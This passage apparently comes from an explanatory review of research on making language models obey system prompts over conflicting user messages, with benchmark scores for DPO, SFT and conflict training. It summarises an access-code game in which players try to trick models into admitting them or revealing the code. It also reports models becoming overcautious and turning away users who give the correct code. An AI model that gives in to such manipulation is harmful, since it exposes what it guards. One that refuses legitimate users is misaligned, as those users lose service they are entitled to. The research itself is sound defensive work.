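Hostile users were a harder case. One test comes from an online game in which players try to trick a model into accepting a false access code or revealing the real one. The score averages the model's resistance to both attacks with how often it admits people who give the correct code. DPO alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 55.5 to 46.9, while SFT followed by DPO raised it to 78.5.

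In Qwen2.5 7B, DPO after the richer SFT had mixed effects on the same test. The model resisted 76% of false codes, up from 36%, but it protected its code less often and admitted only 49% of people with the correct code, down from 85%. A shop's model that behaved this way might turn away ordinary customers.

Training on the SFT data alone could make a model worse. In another test, the model has to stay in its assigned role while the conversation is full of worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score fell from 61.9 to 29.2 after SFT, then rose to 81.0 after DPO. A developer who tested the model only after SFT would probably have abandoned the data.

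Mu and colleagues also improved compliance without any training, by exaggerating the effect of the system prompt. For each candidate token they compute

score = log P(without the rules) + γ · [log P(with the rules) − log P(without the rules)].

Setting γ = 1 gives the model's ordinary prediction, and higher values favour tokens that the system prompt makes more likely. At γ = 1.9, the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 77.2 on system IFEval, up from 66.6 and about the same as with DPO alone. The model could evidently use its system prompt better than it normally did. After SFT and DPO, raising γ added only about a point, so training seems to have brought out much of the same ability.

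Even the best version of this small model failed a third of the tests with real prompts. Lists of banned words and long conversations full of distracting examples remained difficult. Adding more rules also makes failure more likely. Mu and colleagues put between 1 and 20 conditional rules into the system prompt of a text adventure and counted a game as passed only if the model obeyed them all. The pass rates of five much larger models approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though there were no conflicts or hostile users. A model that keeps each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, would keep all of five rules in 59% of games and all of twenty in 12%. The system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected averaged 5.1 rules.

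### Teaching models to rank instructions

More recent work trains models directly on whose instruction should prevail. Zheng and colleagues started with 7,192 prompts from Ai2's constraint training data, each with the constraint in the system message. In half of them, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's message to contradict the constraint. For example, one system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, while the user asks for a meal plan without special formatting. Because the constraint hadn't changed, the team could still use the original checking program as the reward in reinforcement learning.

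The experiments also used a hint in the system prompt for the model to consider how the two messages relate and to prioritize the system prompt. The hint alone raised Qwen3-8B's conflict score from 34.8 to 46.5 but had no effect on Phi-4-mini-reasoning's. The table's scores from before and after training both include the hint, so the difference between them shows only the effect of training.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IHEval conflict before | IHEval conflict after |
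|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3 | 88.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.1 | 87.4 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.3 | 90.2 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 57.1 | 73.5 | 20.0 | 38.3 |

Qwen3-8B gained 17 points in conflicts while its IFEval score fell by less than one. This is among the clearest evidence that the two skills can improve separately. In Phi, which its developer had trained mainly for mathematics, both improved. Training Qwen3-8B with random rewards instead didn't improve its IHEval scores, so more practice at reasoning wasn't enough. Full supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's worked answers improved its handling of conflicts but badly damaged its general reasoning.

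These gains are somewhat easier to achieve because the training and test data overlap. Zheng and colleagues' constraints and IHEval's formatting rules both derive from IFEval. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, avoided this overlap by training on artificial puzzles unlike real customer requests. For example, the system message might tell the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user tells it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. A program carries out both instructions to produce a right and a wrong answer for DPO. The team made 9,544 such pairs.

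They tested the result on four benchmarks of realistic conflicts, including IHEval and IH-Benchmark, and measured

conflict resistance = score with a conflict / score without one.

Average resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 in Gemma 4 12B, which was more resistant to begin with. On eight tests without conflicts, including IFEval, the average rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. The puzzles contain no word limits, shops or access codes, so the models seem to have learned in general to treat a lower-ranking message as material to work on rather than as a command.

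Adding the puzzles to 6,306 pairs from an existing NVIDIA dataset raised resistance by 18.0 and 10.5 points more than that dataset did alone. Chen and colleagues credit the new type of conflict, but the combined set was also two and a half times the size of the original. Training on an equal number of additional pairs from the NVIDIA dataset would show how much of the gain came from the puzzles.

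Other researchers have extended the training to more models and more ranks. *HIPO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to five open models from the Qwen3, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks instead of two: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for each user, the user's message, and data from tools. Five ranks create ten pairs that can conflict, and a model has to learn which rank takes priority in each.

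Training on conflicts can also go too far. In a small fraction of Chen and colleagues' cases, resistance exceeded 100%, meaning a model did its assigned task better when a user tried to interfere than when nobody did. They suggest adding examples without conflicts. HIPO's training data already contain equal numbers of examples with and without conflicts, to keep the model from becoming overcautious. For the shop, the model should still follow a harmless request such as "Please use bullet points", as long as the reply stays within 50 words.
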